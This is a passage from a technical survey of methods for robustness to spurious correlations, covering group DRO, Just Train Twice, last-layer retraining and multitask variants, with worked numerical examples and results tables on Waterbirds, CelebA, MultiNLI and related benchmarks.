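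*A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) points out that the gap may be impossible to compute without labelled target data. Those labels also mattered in an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained a discriminator to identify source examples that didn't resemble the target and gave those examples less weight. In the test with Amazon photographs, this raised accuracy by an average of 14.6 points with 30% of the target data labelled, 9.4 points with 10% labelled, and 0.1 points with none labelled.

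A small labelled sample can reveal a large drop in accuracy but not a modest one. With 100 target photographs, the accuracy of each cow model would have a standard error of about 4 points, so a developer could easily miss the six-point difference between them. Drops in accuracy are harder to detect in rare groups. If only 2% of the photographs showed cows away from pastures, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 20. Sampling the rare group directly is far more efficient, but the developer has to know which group to look for.

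A developer with no target labels but several labelled source domains can hold one domain out and treat it as the target. With data from four hospitals, for example, the developer can train on three, with and without the auxiliary task, and compare the models on the fourth. Repeating the test with each hospital in turn would expose a task that helps at some hospitals and hurts at others. It would miss a spurious correlation that holds at all four but fails at a fifth.

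## How does group-robust training work, and where does it fail?

Instead of leaving out a harmful auxiliary task, a developer who knows what the spurious feature is can keep all the data and change the loss so that the model has to do well on every group, not just on average. The best-known method of this kind is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues applied to large neural networks in the paper that introduced Waterbirds. Nearly all the experiments below train a model on one task, so they test how well these methods handle a spurious link that is already in the data.

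### From the average loss to the worst group

Under ERM, a group's influence depends on its size, so even a large loss on the 56 waterbirds on land barely changes the average.

Distributionally robust optimisation starts from a set 𝒬 of distributions that the model might face, and minimises the expected loss under the worst of them:

min_θ max_{Q ∈ 𝒬} E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

The choice of 𝒬 matters a lot. If it contains every distribution within some distance of the training data, the worst one may be implausible, and the model sacrifices accuracy to prepare for it. Group DRO includes only mixtures of the known groups. Let L_g(θ) be the average loss on group g and q_g that group's share of the mixture. The loss on the mixture is then Σ_g q_g L_g(θ), where the shares can't be negative and sum to 1. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when the worst group has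 all the weight. The objective therefore becomes

min_θ max_g L_g(θ)

If a model's expected loss is below 0.3 on every group, it is also below 0.3 on any mixture of those groups, including a target domain where most waterbirds stand on land. The loss can exceed 0.3 if the images within a group change.

A model with one parameter, θ, shows the trade-off. Suppose 95% of examples have the loss θ² and the other 5% have the loss (1 − θ)². ERM sets θ to 0.05, which gives losses of 0.0025 on the common group and 0.90 on the rare one. Group DRO sets θ to 0.5, where both losses are 0.25. This lowers the worst-group loss from 0.90 to 0.25 but raises the average loss on the training mixture from about 0.05 to 0.25.

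### One update of the group weights

Training could use only the worst group's gradient at every step. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this type unstable in some settings, so theirs changes the weights gradually. On a batch that contains every group, one step works like this:

1. Compute the average loss L_g for each group.
2. Multiply each weight q_g by e^(η_q · L_g), where η_q is a step size.
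3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Move the model's parameters a small step against Σ_g q_g ∇L_g.

If two groups have equal weights of 0.5, losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and η_q = 0.5, the multipliers are e^0.1 ≈ 1.105 and e^0.5 ≈ 1.649. Multiplying gives weights of 0.553 and 0.824, and dividing by their sum, 1.377, gives about 0.40 and 0.60. The next parameter update therefore weights the second group's gradient about 1.5 times as heavily as the first's.

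If the losses stayed fixed, five such updates would bring the weights to 0.12 and 0.88. Usually the extra weight lowers the second group's loss, and the weights stop changing once the two losses are equal.

The researchers analyse a version that draws one example at a time from a randomly chosen group and updates only that group's weight before rescaling all the weights. For convex losses, they prove that its expected error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. Neural network losses aren't convex, so the evidence for neural networks is experimental. The method added less than 5% to the running time.

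### Why not fix the weights in advance?

A simpler approach is to give each group the same fixed total weight, which means upweighting rare examples. In the one-number model above, equal weights give the group DRO solution, θ = 0.5. But suppose the rare group's loss is 4(1 − θ)². Equal weights then give θ = 0.8, with losses of 0.64 on the common group and 0.16 on the rare one. Group DRO gives θ = 2/3, where both losses are about 0.44. Fixed weights of 2/3 for the common group and 1/3 for the rare one would reach the same solution, but a developer wouldn't know to choose them without first solving the group DRO problem.

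Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable fixed weights exist when the losses are convex, under some technical conditions. They also give a non-convex example in which group DRO achieves a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0.

In the experiments, the difference in worst-group accuracy was small on images and large on text. These results came after tuning regularisation strength and stopping time.

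| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Equal total weight for each group | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

On MultiNLI, equal weighting did slightly worse than ERM. The researchers think equal weighting overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others, much as it does in the second version of the one-number model.

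### Networks that fit every training example

The one-number model above can't fit both groups perfectly, but a large network often can. If the model had a separate number for each group, it could set one to 0 and the other to 1, and both losses would be zero. Losses can't be negative, so this solution is optimal both for ERM, which minimises the average loss, and for group DRO, which minimises the worst-group loss. Group DRO's weights also stop changing there, because e^(η_q · L_g) is 1 for every group when all the losses are zero.

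Group DRO can fail when the network is overparameterised. Like the ERM network in the first section, such a network can fit the 56 training images of waterbirds on land without learning to recognise new ones.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this by training networks with ERM and group DRO in three ways: until the network fitted the training data, with a very strong penalty on squared weights, and for only a few passes through the data. The figures are worst-group test accuracies.

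| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard training, group DRO did no better than ERM on CelebA and less than a point better on MultiNLI, but it was 17 points better on Waterbirds. The paper still describes the two methods as performing similarly in this setting. The Waterbirds gain may arise because group DRO's weights affect which solution the network reaches before the losses get close to zero.

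Regularisation made ERM worse on both image datasets, so it doesn't fix the problem of spurious features on its own. It stops the network from fitting every training image, so training has to trade off accuracy on one group against accuracy on another. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, whereas group DRO classified 97.5% correctly. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so group DRO's better training result carried over to new images.

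The penalty had to be 10,000 times its usual strength on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. A stronger penalty didn't help on MultiNLI, where early stopping produced the whole gain. When both methods were stopped early, group DRO's average accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points lower than ERM's.

Even with the strong penalty, the smallest group in Waterbirds had a gap of 15.4 points between training and test accuracy, compared with 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried minimising

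max_g [ L_g(θ) + C/√n_g ]

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g and C is a constant that the developer tunes. At C = 2, the extra term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training therefore aims for a lower loss on the smaller group, to leave room for a larger increase on new data. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. A value of C that was too large improved the small groups at the expense of the large ones.

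### When the benefit of reweighting collapses

A related problem is that methods with fixed weights can lose their advantage during training. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) weighted the loss according to group or class size. Performance deteriorated on several datasets as training went on, so they also reported results from the checkpoint with the best worst-group validation accuracy.

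As a network becomes more confident on its training data, the weighted solution can drift towards the unweighted one. A short calculation suggests why. Under log loss, an example that the model classifies correctly with log-odds m has a loss of about e^(−m) when m is large. Giving it 20 times the weight raises this to 20·e^(−m), or about e^(−(m − 3.0)), so it affects training about as much as an unweighted example whose log-odds are 3 lower. A shift of 3 matters a lot when typical log-odds are around 4, but very little when they reach 40.

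Group DRO can adjust its weights during training, but it can still fail if training runs too long. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 88.3% with early stopping and 41.1% after full training. A developer therefore has to know when to stop, and can't tell when from average accuracy.

### Just Train Twice

Labelling every training example by group, as group DRO requires, can be expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a model's own mistakes instead:

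1. Train a first model with ERM for a limited number of steps.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies into an error set E.
3. Train a second model from the start, counting each example in E λ_up times and every other example once.

The second model's loss is

λ_up · Σ_{i ∈ E} ℓ_i + Σ_{i ∉ E} ℓ_i

The idea is that a partly trained model has learned the easy spurious feature, so its errors are mostly examples that contradict it. Training of the first model has to stop early, because a model that fits every training example makes no errors to use in the second stage. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) also names overfitting in the first stage as a weakness of the method. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when the first stage lasted 40 to 60 passes through the data, and lower outside that range.

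The error set on Waterbirds contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). Those 49 made up 19.1% of the set, so it must have held about 257 images. If every image in the error set counted 20 times, waterbirds on land would rise from 1.2% to about 10% of the training data.

More than half of the error set was waterbirds on water, whose background matches the label. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first model misclassified them because waterbirds are less common than landbirds. These images still helped, as removing them from the set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the set with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%, so the method seems to work by changing the balance of groups rather than by finding particularly informative images.

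Across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, Just Train Twice closed an average of 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO. It closed 95% of the gap on CivilComments, but balancing the toxic and non-toxic labels does about as well there, so that result is weak evidence that the error set helps. On MultiNLI it closed only 48%. Just Train Twice also lowered average accuracy, by 7.6 points on CelebA.

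CVaR DRO, a more general alternative, minimises the average loss over the fraction of examples with the highest current loss. It also needs no group labels in training, but its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 75.9%, compared with 72.6% for ERM in the same study. The highest-loss examples kept changing during training, and at times they included as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land. Recomputing Just Train Twice's error set every 10 passes caused a similar problem and lowered its worst-group accuracy to 77.1%.

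### Retraining only the last layer

Both methods so far change how the whole network is trained. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train a network with ordinary ERM, then keep the encoder fixed and replace only the final layer. They fit the new layer on a small dataset in which every group is equally common. To build it from validation data, they keep all the examples from the smallest group and sample the same number from each of the others. They repeat the sampling and fitting ten times and average the resulting weights. The new layer is a logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute values of its weights, which can set the weights of unneeded features to zero.

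The table shows worst-group accuracies from their comparison. The figures for Just Train Twice and group DRO match those Liu and colleagues reported.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Just Train Twice | Tuning on validation data | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | Tuning and retraining on validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
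| Group DRO | Training, and tuning on validation data | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Last-layer retraining matched or beat group DRO on two datasets, came close on a third and was 3 points behind on MultiNLI. It had one advantage, because it trains the final layer on validation examples that group DRO uses only for tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has group labels for validation examples should train on those examples too.

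A new final layer can only reweight features that the encoder already produces, so the encoder must have learned to represent the birds quite well, even though the original final layer relied too heavily on the backgrounds. Tests on images of birds against a plain grey background support this. A network trained on the usual Waterbirds images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey-background ones. Another network, trained with every waterbird on water and every landbird on land, scored 38.4% and 94%. A network trained only on grey-background images reached 95.5%.

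These networks had been pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and may have learned many of their bird features there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks on artificial images made of two halves. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, which was an easy spurious feature, and the bottom half showed a harder core feature, such as a coat or a dress. When the two halves always agreed in training, the network didn't use the bottom half and got every example in the worst group wrong. A new final layer could still recover the core feature accurately when it was a handwritten digit or an item of clothing, but not when it was a small photograph of a car or a truck. It could recover the cars and trucks too if the training data contained some counterexamples, with the halves agreeing in 95% or 99% of images.

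Most of group DRO's advantage also comes from the final layer. On Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% with ERM and 90.6% with early-stopped group DRO. After they retrained each network's final layer on balanced data, the accuracies were 91.1% and 90%. Across six image and text datasets, none of the group-robust methods they tried beat ERM by more than 1 to 2 points after this step. A better encoder made more difference. With a newer image network as the encoder, ERM followed by last-layer retraining reached 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA.

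In the cow example, balanced data would remove the link between the cow and pasture labels, so a new head trained on that data could repair the model without changing the encoder. This wouldn't work with the encoder that learned only to predict the pasture, because it had discarded the information about the cow.

Retraining the last layer can also be too weak when the encoder strongly favours the wrong feature. ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture. On images where shape and texture conflict, a standard network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

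Training the final layer on new data seems to matter. Kirichenko and colleagues found that held-out data worked significantly better than reusing training data. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) similarly divides the training set, with one part for the encoder and another for the classifier, and reports results that compare well with both group DRO and Just Train Twice.

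### Labels on the validation data

Just Train Twice needs no group labels for training, but Liu and colleagues still used them to choose its settings. When they chose by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. ERM did better than this on both datasets (72.6% and 47.2%) when its settings were chosen by worst-group accuracy. Kulkarni and colleagues similarly found that the choice of checkpoint often mattered more than the training method. Selecting for average accuracy tended to favour weaker regularisation and longer training, the conditions under which reweighting stops helping.

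Just Train Twice can work with few labelled validation images. It still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 of them, but fell to 76.0% with half as many. On CelebA, 993 images were enough, which is a twentieth of the usual validation set.

The developer still has to know which groups to label. This could be the main obstacle in a new domain, where it may be unclear which auxiliary task introduced which feature.

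### Groups that miss the spurious feature

Group DRO can fail even when every example has a group label, if the groups don't separate the examples that contradict the spurious link from the rest. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) give a small example in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*. In a version with cows, a developer has two equally large collections of photographs, each half pastures and half beaches, and treats each collection as a group.

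| Share of photographs that show a cow | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Pasture | 100% | 50% |
| Beach | 50% | 0% |

In the combined data, 75% of the pastures and 25% of the beaches have cows. Giving more weight to pastures without cows would weaken the link between cows and pastures, but these pastures appear only in the second collection. Giving that collection more weight also gives more weight to its beaches without cows, which strengthen the link. If the first collection has weight q, cows appear in a share 0.5 + 0.5q of the pastures and 0.5q of the beaches. The difference is 50 percentage points for every value of q, so no choice of group weights can weaken the link.

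Zhou and colleagues built groups with this kind of conflict from CelebA. One group contained all the blond women and no blond men, while the other contained all 1,387 blond men but also 48,749 dark-haired women. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.1% with the usual four groups to 42.9% with these two, barely above ERM's 40.1%. On MultiNLI, a conflicting partition lowered group DRO's accuracy from 77.9% to 69.7%, slightly below ERM's 70.8%.

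Those partitions were designed to cause trouble, but a more natural one did similar damage. On a collection of abusive and ordinary tweets, group DRO reached 56.0% when the data was grouped by both dialect and label. Grouped by dialect alone, it reached 35.2%, compared with 34.3% for ERM, so knowing the spurious attribute isn't enough if the groups ignore the label.

Sagawa and colleagues, by contrast, reported that group DRO could keep its high worst-group accuracy with imperfect groups. The two results are compatible because some imperfect partitions, unlike the one with the cows, still allow a mixture that weakens the spurious link.

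Zhou and colleagues' remedy also changes the weights of individual examples within each group, so that training can emphasise the blond men without emphasising the dark-haired women in the same group. With the conflicting groups, it reached 82.9% on CelebA, 75.3% on MultiNLI and 48.4% on the tweets. Average accuracy on the tweets fell from about 80% to 72%. The researchers still chose their models using the correct groups in the validation data, so the method can work with bad groups in training but needs correct ones for model selection.

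### Small and noisy groups

Even when the groups are correct, the worst one is often tiny, and group DRO may give it a large weight. Nguyen notes that the method can overfit to small groups and so needs strong regularisation. Wrong labels also matter more in a small group. A single mislabelled image makes up 1.8% of a group of 56, but 0.02% of the whole Waterbirds training set. Just Train Twice has a similar problem. When an image's label is wrong, a good first model will often predict a different label, and the second stage then treats the image as an error and gives it extra weight.

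Waterbirds has known labelling errors, including three landbird species labelled "waterbird". In a recent comparison, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 90.6% with the original labels and 94.1% with corrected ones. Correct test labels may account for part of that difference, which is larger than the differences between most of the leading methods on this dataset.

That comparison comes from Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, who study a further risk with small groups. Group DRO assumes that the training examples in a group represent that group at test time. A few dozen images may not. Their method lets both the proportions of the groups and the contents of each group vary:

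𝒬 = { Σ_g q_g Q_g : the distance between Q_g and P_g is at most ε/√n_g }

P_g is the training distribution of group g, Q_g is a possible test distribution for that group, and ε is a constant that the developer sets. An ambiguity set is the set of distributions that training prepares for, and this one is hierarchical because it has two levels. Setting ε = 0 gives ordinary group DRO. The distance between P_g and Q_g is how far examples have to move, without changing their labels, in the space of features just before the final layer. In Waterbirds, the smallest group is allowed to move about eight times as far as the largest.

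In practice, each training step shifts an example's features in the direction that increases the loss most, up to the limit for its group, and then applies group DRO to the shifted features. This objective is an upper bound on the exact one, because some shifted features may not correspond to any real image. The limit shrinks as 1/√n_g, like the earlier correction C/√n_g. But that correction only changes how much weight a group gets, whereas this method also trains the model on altered versions of the group's examples.

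Jo and colleagues made new versions of the benchmarks in which the smallest group differs between training and testing. In their CelebA, blond men never wear glasses in training and always wear them in the test. In their Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are waterfowl in training and seabirds in the test. The figures are worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs.

| Method | CelebA, original | CelebA, changed | Waterbirds, original | Waterbirds, changed |
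|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% | 90.6% | 91.7% |
| Last-layer retraining on training data | 80.7% | 50.3% | 90.2% | 89.2% |
| Hierarchical method | 90.4% | 72.1% | 90.8% | 93.7% |

Glasses lowered group DRO's score on CelebA by almost 30 points, even though it had a correct group label for every training image. The hierarchical method recovered about 12 of those points but lost 1.1 points of average accuracy, and it still scored 18 points below its own result on the original test. On Waterbirds, the changed version appears easier than the original. Jo and colleagues attribute this to the mislabelled species, and with corrected labels the original is easier, as expected. The table's version of last-layer retraining reuses training data, so its results probably understate what the method can do with held-out data.

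On the original datasets, the newer methods in this comparison have little advantage over group DRO, a 2019 method that came within two points of the best result on Waterbirds, CelebA and a dataset of coloured digits. Many of the remaining gains on these benchmarks are therefore smaller than the effect of correcting labels or changing who wears glasses. But Jo and colleagues designed both the harder tests and a method to pass them, so independent tests would be more convincing.

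### Labels on a continuous scale

All these methods define a group by a label and an attribute, such as "blond" and "male". If the model predicts a number, such as a person's age, these groups don't exist until someone divides the scale into bins. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens then in *Shortcut to Nowhere*.

One dataset has 17,620 training photographs of faces, with age as the label and race, in five categories, as the spurious attribute. Dividing age into a hundred one-year bins would make 500 groups with an average of 35 images each, and many would be empty. Ten-year bins would average about 350 images per group, but a model could still use race to guess a person's age within each bin. Group DRO can't increase the weight of a combination of age and race that has no training examples.

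The researchers compared methods on this dataset and two others. One contains webcam pictures of the sky, where the label is the temperature and the attribute is the camera. The other contains satellite images, where the label is a poverty index and the attribute is the country. The figures are mean absolute errors, so lower is better.

| Method | Age from faces | Temperature from sky | Poverty from satellite images |
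|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 7.39 | 3.68 | 0.504 |
| Weights inversely proportional to frequency | 8.42 | 4.25 | 0.522 |
| Group DRO | 7.43 | 3.62 | 0.492 |
| Smoothed weights | 7.30 | 3.54 | 0.486 |

Group DRO hardly differed from ERM, and simple reweighting raised the overall error on all three datasets. For the worst category of the attribute, group DRO lowered the error slightly on faces and satellite images but not on the sky pictures. Across all the study's measures, its average rank was 5.68, compared with 6.41 for ERM and 3.55 for the smoothed weights.

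The smoothed weights are Xu and colleagues' own method. In their experiments, a model's error grew gradually as the label moved away from the range common for an attribute, so they treat neighbouring ages as related. A photograph gets a large weight only if there are few others of a similar age, both in its own category and in categories with similar age distributions. The overall gains over ERM on images are modest, about 1% to 4%.

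Reweighting was more useful on a fourth dataset, where a language model predicted how long a program takes to run and the spurious attribute was the programming language. The average error was 268.7 milliseconds with ERM, 253.7 with simple reweighting and 243.4 with smoothed weights. For the rarest combinations of running time and language, smoothing lowered the error from 529.8 to 440.2. The experiments on this dataset didn't include group DRO.

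## Does group-robust training work with several tasks, biases or domains?

Group-robust training can break the link between two tasks' labels if the developer defines the groups by combinations of those labels. But each extra yes-or-no task doubles the number of groups, and breaking only some of the links can make a model worse on examples where the remaining links don't hold.

### Groups built from task labels

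Suppose a developer has 1,000 photographs, each with a cow label and a pasture label, and the labels agree in 900 of them. The two labels divide the photographs into four cells. Giving each cell the same total weight works out as follows:

| Cell | Photographs | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow, pasture | 450 | 0.56 | 250 |
| Cow, no pasture | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| No cow, pasture | 50 | 5 | 250 |
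| No cow, no pasture | 450 | 0.56 | 250 |

Cows now make up half the weight among pasture photographs and half among the rest, so the two labels are independent. This is the m = 0.5 case of the earlier two-label model, where the best predictor of "cow" ignores the pasture feature even with unlimited data. That predictor loses the five points of accuracy that the pasture feature added on familiar photographs.

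This works only if the pasture feature depends on nothing but the pasture label. If it also helped explain noise in the cow feature, as the hospital did in the faint-haze example, the best predictor would still use it. Each photograph in the cow loss must also have both labels. Only the cow loss uses the weights, so the scene head can still learn from photographs without cow labels.

Uneven weights make the estimates noisier. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², these 1,000 photographs are about as informative as 360 equally weighted ones. Equal cell weights also change how common each label is. If cows appear in 20% of photographs, a developer can make the labels independent and keep both labels' proportions by weighting each photograph by P(a)·P(b)/P(a, b), where a and b are its two labels.

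Group DRO minimises the worst cell's loss instead, which may not make the labels independent. Suppose the cows away from pastures are blurry and hard to recognise, so group DRO gives their cell a weight of 0.4 and the other three cells 0.2 each. Cows then have half the weight in pastures but two-thirds elsewhere, which creates a new link between the labels because the absence of a pasture is now a clue to "cow". These weights may still be the right compromise for the worst cell.

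A penalty can set training anywhere between these two approaches. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) subtracts λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the group weights and equal weights from the group DRO objective. For fixed losses L_g, the weights are then proportional to e^(L_g/λ). For two groups with losses of 0.2 and 1.0, the weights are 0.48 and 0.52 at λ = 10, 0.31 and 0.69 at λ = 1, and almost 0 and 1 at λ = 0.1.

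With T yes-or-no tasks there are 2^T cells, so ten tasks would divide the 1,000 photographs among 1,024 cells. A single-task dataset can also have too few images in some cells. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) examines seven possible spurious attributes in CelebA, including heavy makeup, a big nose and pale skin. Combined with hair colour, they would make 256 cells with an average of about 636 images each, but the rarest combinations could have almost none.

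### Robustness over tasks

Group DRO can also treat each task as a group. The objective is then min_θ max_t L_t(θ), where L_t is the average loss on task t. This protects the worst task but not the rare examples within a task. In the cow example, using the background lowers the average cow loss on the training data, so if cow recognition were the worst task, this objective would encourage the model to use the background more. It could also make the main task worse to improve an auxiliary task whose performance doesn't matter in itself.

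*Balancing Average and Worst-case Accuracy in Multitask Learning* (Michel, Ruder and Yogatama, 2021) covers cases where every task matters. They point out that plain DRO can get stuck on a task that is harder than the rest. If task A's loss can't fall below 1.0 and task B's loss is 0.8 but could still fall, DRO puts all the weight on A, and B stops improving. DRO also doesn't account for whether training on one task helps another, and its weights can swing back and forth between two competing tasks.

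Their method, Lookahead-DRO, estimates what each task's loss would be after a small training step on each of the others:

M_ij = ℓ_i − η · ⟨∇ℓ_i, ∇ℓ_j⟩

Here ℓ_i is the current loss on task i, and M_ij is the estimated loss on task i after a step of size η on task j. The algorithm chooses the training weights that minimise the worst estimated loss. If several sets of weights tie, it picks the most even one. In the example above, no choice of weights can lower A's loss, so A and B get equal weight and B keeps improving.

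In practice the estimates are noisy, so the researchers adjusted the weights gradually and recomputed the gradient products only every 100 or 1,000 steps.

On CIFAR-100, split into 20 tasks with five classes each, Lookahead-DRO reached a worst-task accuracy similar to plain DRO's without lowering average accuracy. Its advantage shrank as the network grew, which suggests that the method is most useful when capacity is limited. The comparison may slightly favour Lookahead-DRO, because the researchers plotted the best test results over nine settings for it, five for DRO and one for equal weighting.

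In a larger experiment, they trained a language model on 39 languages and measured its perplexity on each, which is the exponential of the average log loss per token (lower is better). Because some languages are harder to predict than others, they also calculated how far each perplexity exceeded that of a model trained only on that language.

| Training | Average perplexity | Worst perplexity | Average excess | Worst excess |
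|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 23.9 | 48.7 | 128% | 198% |
| DRO | 24.5 | 35.1 | 143% | 287% |
| DRO on loss above the single-language model's | 23.9 | 50.7 | 127% | 169% |
| Lookahead-DRO | 23.6 | 55.5 | 126% | 192% |

DRO had the lowest worst-case perplexity because it concentrated on the hardest languages, but it left another language much further behind its single-language model. Correcting for difficulty gave the lowest worst-case excess, although it required training 39 extra models. Lookahead-DRO was only slightly better than equal weighting, and the results have no error bars. The experiment trained and tested on the same kind of text, so it doesn't show whether any of these methods would help with a spurious correlation.

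### When fixing one shortcut makes another worse

Extra tasks can introduce several spurious features at once. A developer who adds scene and tractor recognition might balance the data so that the cow label no longer correlates with pastures, but leave its correlation with tractors.

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called UrbanCars to study this problem in a single task. The model has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each image also has an urban or country background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both are mismatched in only 0.25% of images. With a third independent cue of the same strength, all three would be mismatched in only one image in 8,000.

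The researchers trained group DRO with labels for the background, the object or both. The last three columns show how many points lower accuracy is than on familiar data when the named cue doesn't match the car.

| Training | Accuracy on familiar data | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
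| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

With labels for one cue, group DRO reduced the drop for that cue but more than doubled the drop for the other. With labels for both, it reduced all three drops, but performance on familiar data fell by 6 points. Last-layer retraining showed the same pattern, with smaller effects.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues interpret this as the model relying more on the unlabelled cue. But the drop can grow even if that reliance stays the same. Suppose the car's own appearance identifies its type 84% of the time, as the animal did in the cow example, and both cues are easy to recognise. Each cue then adds ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, to the log-odds of the correct answer when it matches the car's type, and subtracts the same amount when it doesn't. The table gives the accuracy of the best classifier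 that uses both cues and of the best one that ignores the background.

| Mismatched cue | Uses both cues | Ignores the background |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 99% |
| Background only | 84% | 99% |
| Object only | 84% | 32% |
| Both | 3% | 32% |

When only the object is misleading, a matching background cancels its effect. Removing the background from the calculation also removes this correction, and accuracy drops from 84% to 32%. When both cues mislead, removing the background raises accuracy, as it did in the UrbanCars experiment. To test whether the model also relies more on the object, one could replace only the object in each image and measure the change in the model's log-odds.

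Methods that infer the groups also have trouble, because networks learn the cues at different times. After one pass through the data, an ERM model's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The results of Just Train Twice, which infers groups from an early model's mistakes, therefore depended on when that model's training stopped. Stopping after one pass increased the drop from a mismatched object to 13.3 points, while stopping after two increased the drop from a mismatched background to 23.3 points.

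The same study found a similar trade-off in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark. Adding a watermark to test images lowered overall accuracy by an average of 10.7 points across the models tested. Training on images with altered textures made a network rely less on texture but increased the watermark's effect on its accuracy for cartons.

The paper's own method trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image, then combines their predictions according to which alteration a new image most resembles. On UrbanCars, the three accuracy drops were only 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with 96.7% accuracy on familiar data. The method needs no labels for the cues, but the developer has to know what they are and how to alter them.

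### Balancing the groups' gradients

In *Improving Robustness to Multiple Spurious Correlations by Multi-Objective Optimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) treat good performance on each group as a separate objective. They group examples by which biases they follow, so two biases give four groups: examples that follow both, only the first, only the second, or neither. Each group contains every class, so with two classes there are half as many groups as there would be if they also split the groups by class.

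A model is Pareto-optimal if lowering one group's loss would require raising another's. The researchers want the Pareto-optimal model with the smallest worst-group loss, which they call the minimax Pareto solution. Training adjusts the model to minimise the weighted loss Σ_g w_g L_g. From time to time, it also adjusts the weights to reduce

Σ_g w_g L_g + λ · ‖Σ_g w_g ∇L_g‖²

The second term is small when the groups' weighted gradients cancel out. For example, if one group's gradient is −1 and another's is 4, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a sum of zero. Groups with small gradients therefore tend to get large weights.

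Minimising the first term also favours groups with a low loss, the opposite of what group DRO does. The researchers argue that this works because a network quickly memorises the rarest group, so its training loss falls and group DRO gives it less weight. But if the rarest group had a high training loss, the new method might wrongly reduce that group's weight.

The method was tested on MultiCelebA, a set of face photographs labeled by whether the person has high cheekbones. Gender and age both correlate with the label in the training set, and only 0.22% of the images go against both correlations. The results are averages over three runs.

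| Training | Follows both biases | Contradicts both biases | Average of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 98.2% | 19.0% | 63.8% |
| Last-layer retraining on training data | 91.3% | 28.5% | 62.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 76.1% | 51.9% | 64.7% |
| Group DRO | 81.2% | 74.6% | 78.4% |
| Upweighting rare groups | 79.0% | 78.7% | 79.4% |
| Kim, Kang and colleagues' method | 82.4% | 82.6% | 82.9% |

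The new method beat group DRO by 8 points on the rarest group. Its advantage over simple upweighting is less certain, because upweighting's average varied by 3.4 points between runs. The new method also did about 16 points worse than ERM on images that follow both biases, which make up 91% of the training set.

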